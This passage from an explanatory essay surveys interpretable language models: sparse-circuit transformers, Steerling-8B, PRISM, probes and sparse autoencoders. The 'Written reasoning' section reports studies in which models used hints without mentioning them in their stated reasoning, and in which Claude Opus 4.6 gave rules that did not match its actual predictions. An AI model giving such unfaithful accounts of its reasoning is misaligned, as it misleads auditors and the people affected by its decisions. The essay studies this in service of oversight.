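The researchers then looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks while they held everything else at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One of them decides whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark:

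1. One internal signal marks the position of the opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double.
2. At the end of the text, an attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second.
3. The model outputs the matching mark.

The whole circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. When the researchers disabled only the parts in their circuits, the models did much worse on the tasks, so they do use those parts.

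Sparse models are easier to interpret, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied closely. They think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability, though they hope to build one as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

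Even weight-sparse transformers are mostly unexplained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that about 15% of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and 10% in another had a meaning of their own, compared with about 1% in an ordinary model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a kind of sparsity that takes less compute and limits how many neurons can be active at once. In its experiments, moderately wider layers could offset the loss from extreme sparsity.

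### Language models with a readable last step

Other researchers leave most of the transformer unchanged and constrain only its final step. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* does this with named concepts for both text classification and generation, and users can strengthen or weaken a concept to change what the model writes. But a list of concepts always leaves something out, and a 2026 survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, notes that such models often lose accuracy as a result.

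The largest of these models is Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights. Madsen and colleagues, who work for the company Guide Labs, had software label its training text with more than 33,000 concepts. The finished model splits its internal list of numbers into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. The score of a possible next token *y* is then a sum:

score(*y*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *k*<sub>*i*</sub>(*K*<sub>*i*</sub>·*W*<sub>*y*</sub>) + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *u*<sub>*j*</sub>(*U*<sub>*j*</sub>·*W*<sub>*y*</sub>) + *ε*·*W*<sub>*y*</sub>

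Here *k*<sub>*i*</sub> is how strongly named concept *i* is present, *K*<sub>*i*</sub> is that concept's list of numbers, and *W*<sub>*y*</sub> is the token's list. The second sum covers the unnamed concepts in the same way, and *ε* is the remainder. Each prediction uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. For the word "goal", a reader might see that the concept "football" added 2 to the score and "business planning" added 0.3.

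The reader can't see why the model classified the text as being about football, because the layers that do this are an ordinary transformer. The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls the model the first inherently interpretable language model, but Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim people can understand the entire model. On their measure, concepts, including unnamed ones, account for 88% of the scores. They considered removing the remainder so that concepts would account for all of the scores, but kept it because the model lost too much ability without it.

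Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size, which used two to 16 times as much computing, averaged 57.8%, and the best of them, OLMo 2, reached 67.3%. Because these models differ in data and training, the gap doesn't show how much the concept step reduces performance. To measure this, Madsen and colleagues trained much smaller models with and without the step. They report that the reduction stayed small as they increased the computing about a thousandfold.

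PRISM, from Harvard and Guide Labs, uses training examples where Steerling uses named concepts. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a text version of the prototype network that recognises birds. Each prediction is the sum of contributions from a few prototypes and a remainder, and each prototype stands for a group of similar training passages. If a prototype leads to unwanted text, a developer can reduce its influence without retraining the model. Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary models of matching design, which makes any loss in performance easier to judge.

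| Model | Size | What people can follow | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Whole circuits for simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computing |
| PRISM | 130 million to 1.6 billion weights | The last step, apart from a remainder | At most 2.5 percentage points of average accuracy |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion weights | The last step, apart from unnamed concepts and a remainder | Small in matched tests of smaller models |

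Neither PRISM nor Steerling-8B is an interpretable model as defined here, because people can't follow how either gets from the text to its prototypes or concepts. They resemble AsymMirai, whose comparison of features is readable but whose features come from an opaque image network.

### Looking inside a finished model

Researchers also try to understand models that were not designed to be interpretable. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour. One of its tools is the probe, a small model trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is negative, from the network's internal values. Another is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents those values as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

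Probes and sparse autoencoders give post-hoc explanations, so the old objection that such explanations may not be faithful to the model applies to them. Madsen and colleagues point out that a successful probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. They also cite research in which sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features, and in which random versions did as well as trained ones on some standard tests. Their company sells an alternative, which gives them a commercial interest. But Barez and colleagues, who surveyed the field, also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among its risks.

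Mechanistic interpretability has one advantage over LIME or SHAP. Researchers can change a number inside the model and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

Gao and colleagues studied a circuit that decides whether to close a list in Python with one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model did make these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, which nobody can interpret. The researchers found this fault by explaining only a tiny part of one model.

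### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not fully explain the answer. In a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. A model that switched to the suggested answer when it saw the hint had evidently used it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

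Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, did poorly on a different test. Garnelo and Czarnecki had it classify points in 20 artificial problems, each with two features, and state the rule it had used. Its predictions fitted the data in ten problems, but in four of those ten, the stated rule would have given a clearly different pattern. A borrower who was refused a loan and given such a rule as the reason could be contesting something that had played no part in the decision.

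An auditor can still learn a lot from unreliable reasoning. If a model's written reasoning mentions an improper hint in 25% of the cases where the model uses one, and each case is independent, an auditor who reads 20 such cases has a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.75<sup>20</sup>) of finding at least one mention to investigate. But the 25% is an average over several kinds of hint, and if the reasoning never mentions one kind, reading more of it won't help. Written reasoning is therefore useful for finding faults, but a fault it doesn't mention may still exist.

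### The price of capability or the result of research spending

Those who think capable models have to be opaque can point to the sparse transformers, which need at least 100 times as much computing to match ordinary models, and to the remainder that Madsen and colleagues decided to keep. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that very capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply. If so, banning opaque frontier models would mean giving up their abilities.

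Others reply that hardly anyone has tried to build interpretable frontier models. Developers usually train the most capable model they can and try to explain it afterwards, so opaque designs have had years of refinement that interpretable ones haven't. Small decision trees also looked inaccurate when CART was the standard way to find them. The main training run for the interpretable model Steerling-8B used 320 graphics processors for about three weeks, which is very little computing by the standards of frontier laboratories.

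The second view is more convincing for a model's last step, where PRISM scored at most 2.5 points below matched models, although that comparison stopped at 1.6 billion weights, far below the size of a frontier model. The first view is more convincing for the calculation as a whole, because nobody has made that readable in a model of useful size. A laboratory could test both views by training two large models on the same data with the same amount of compute, one of them constrained to be easier to read.
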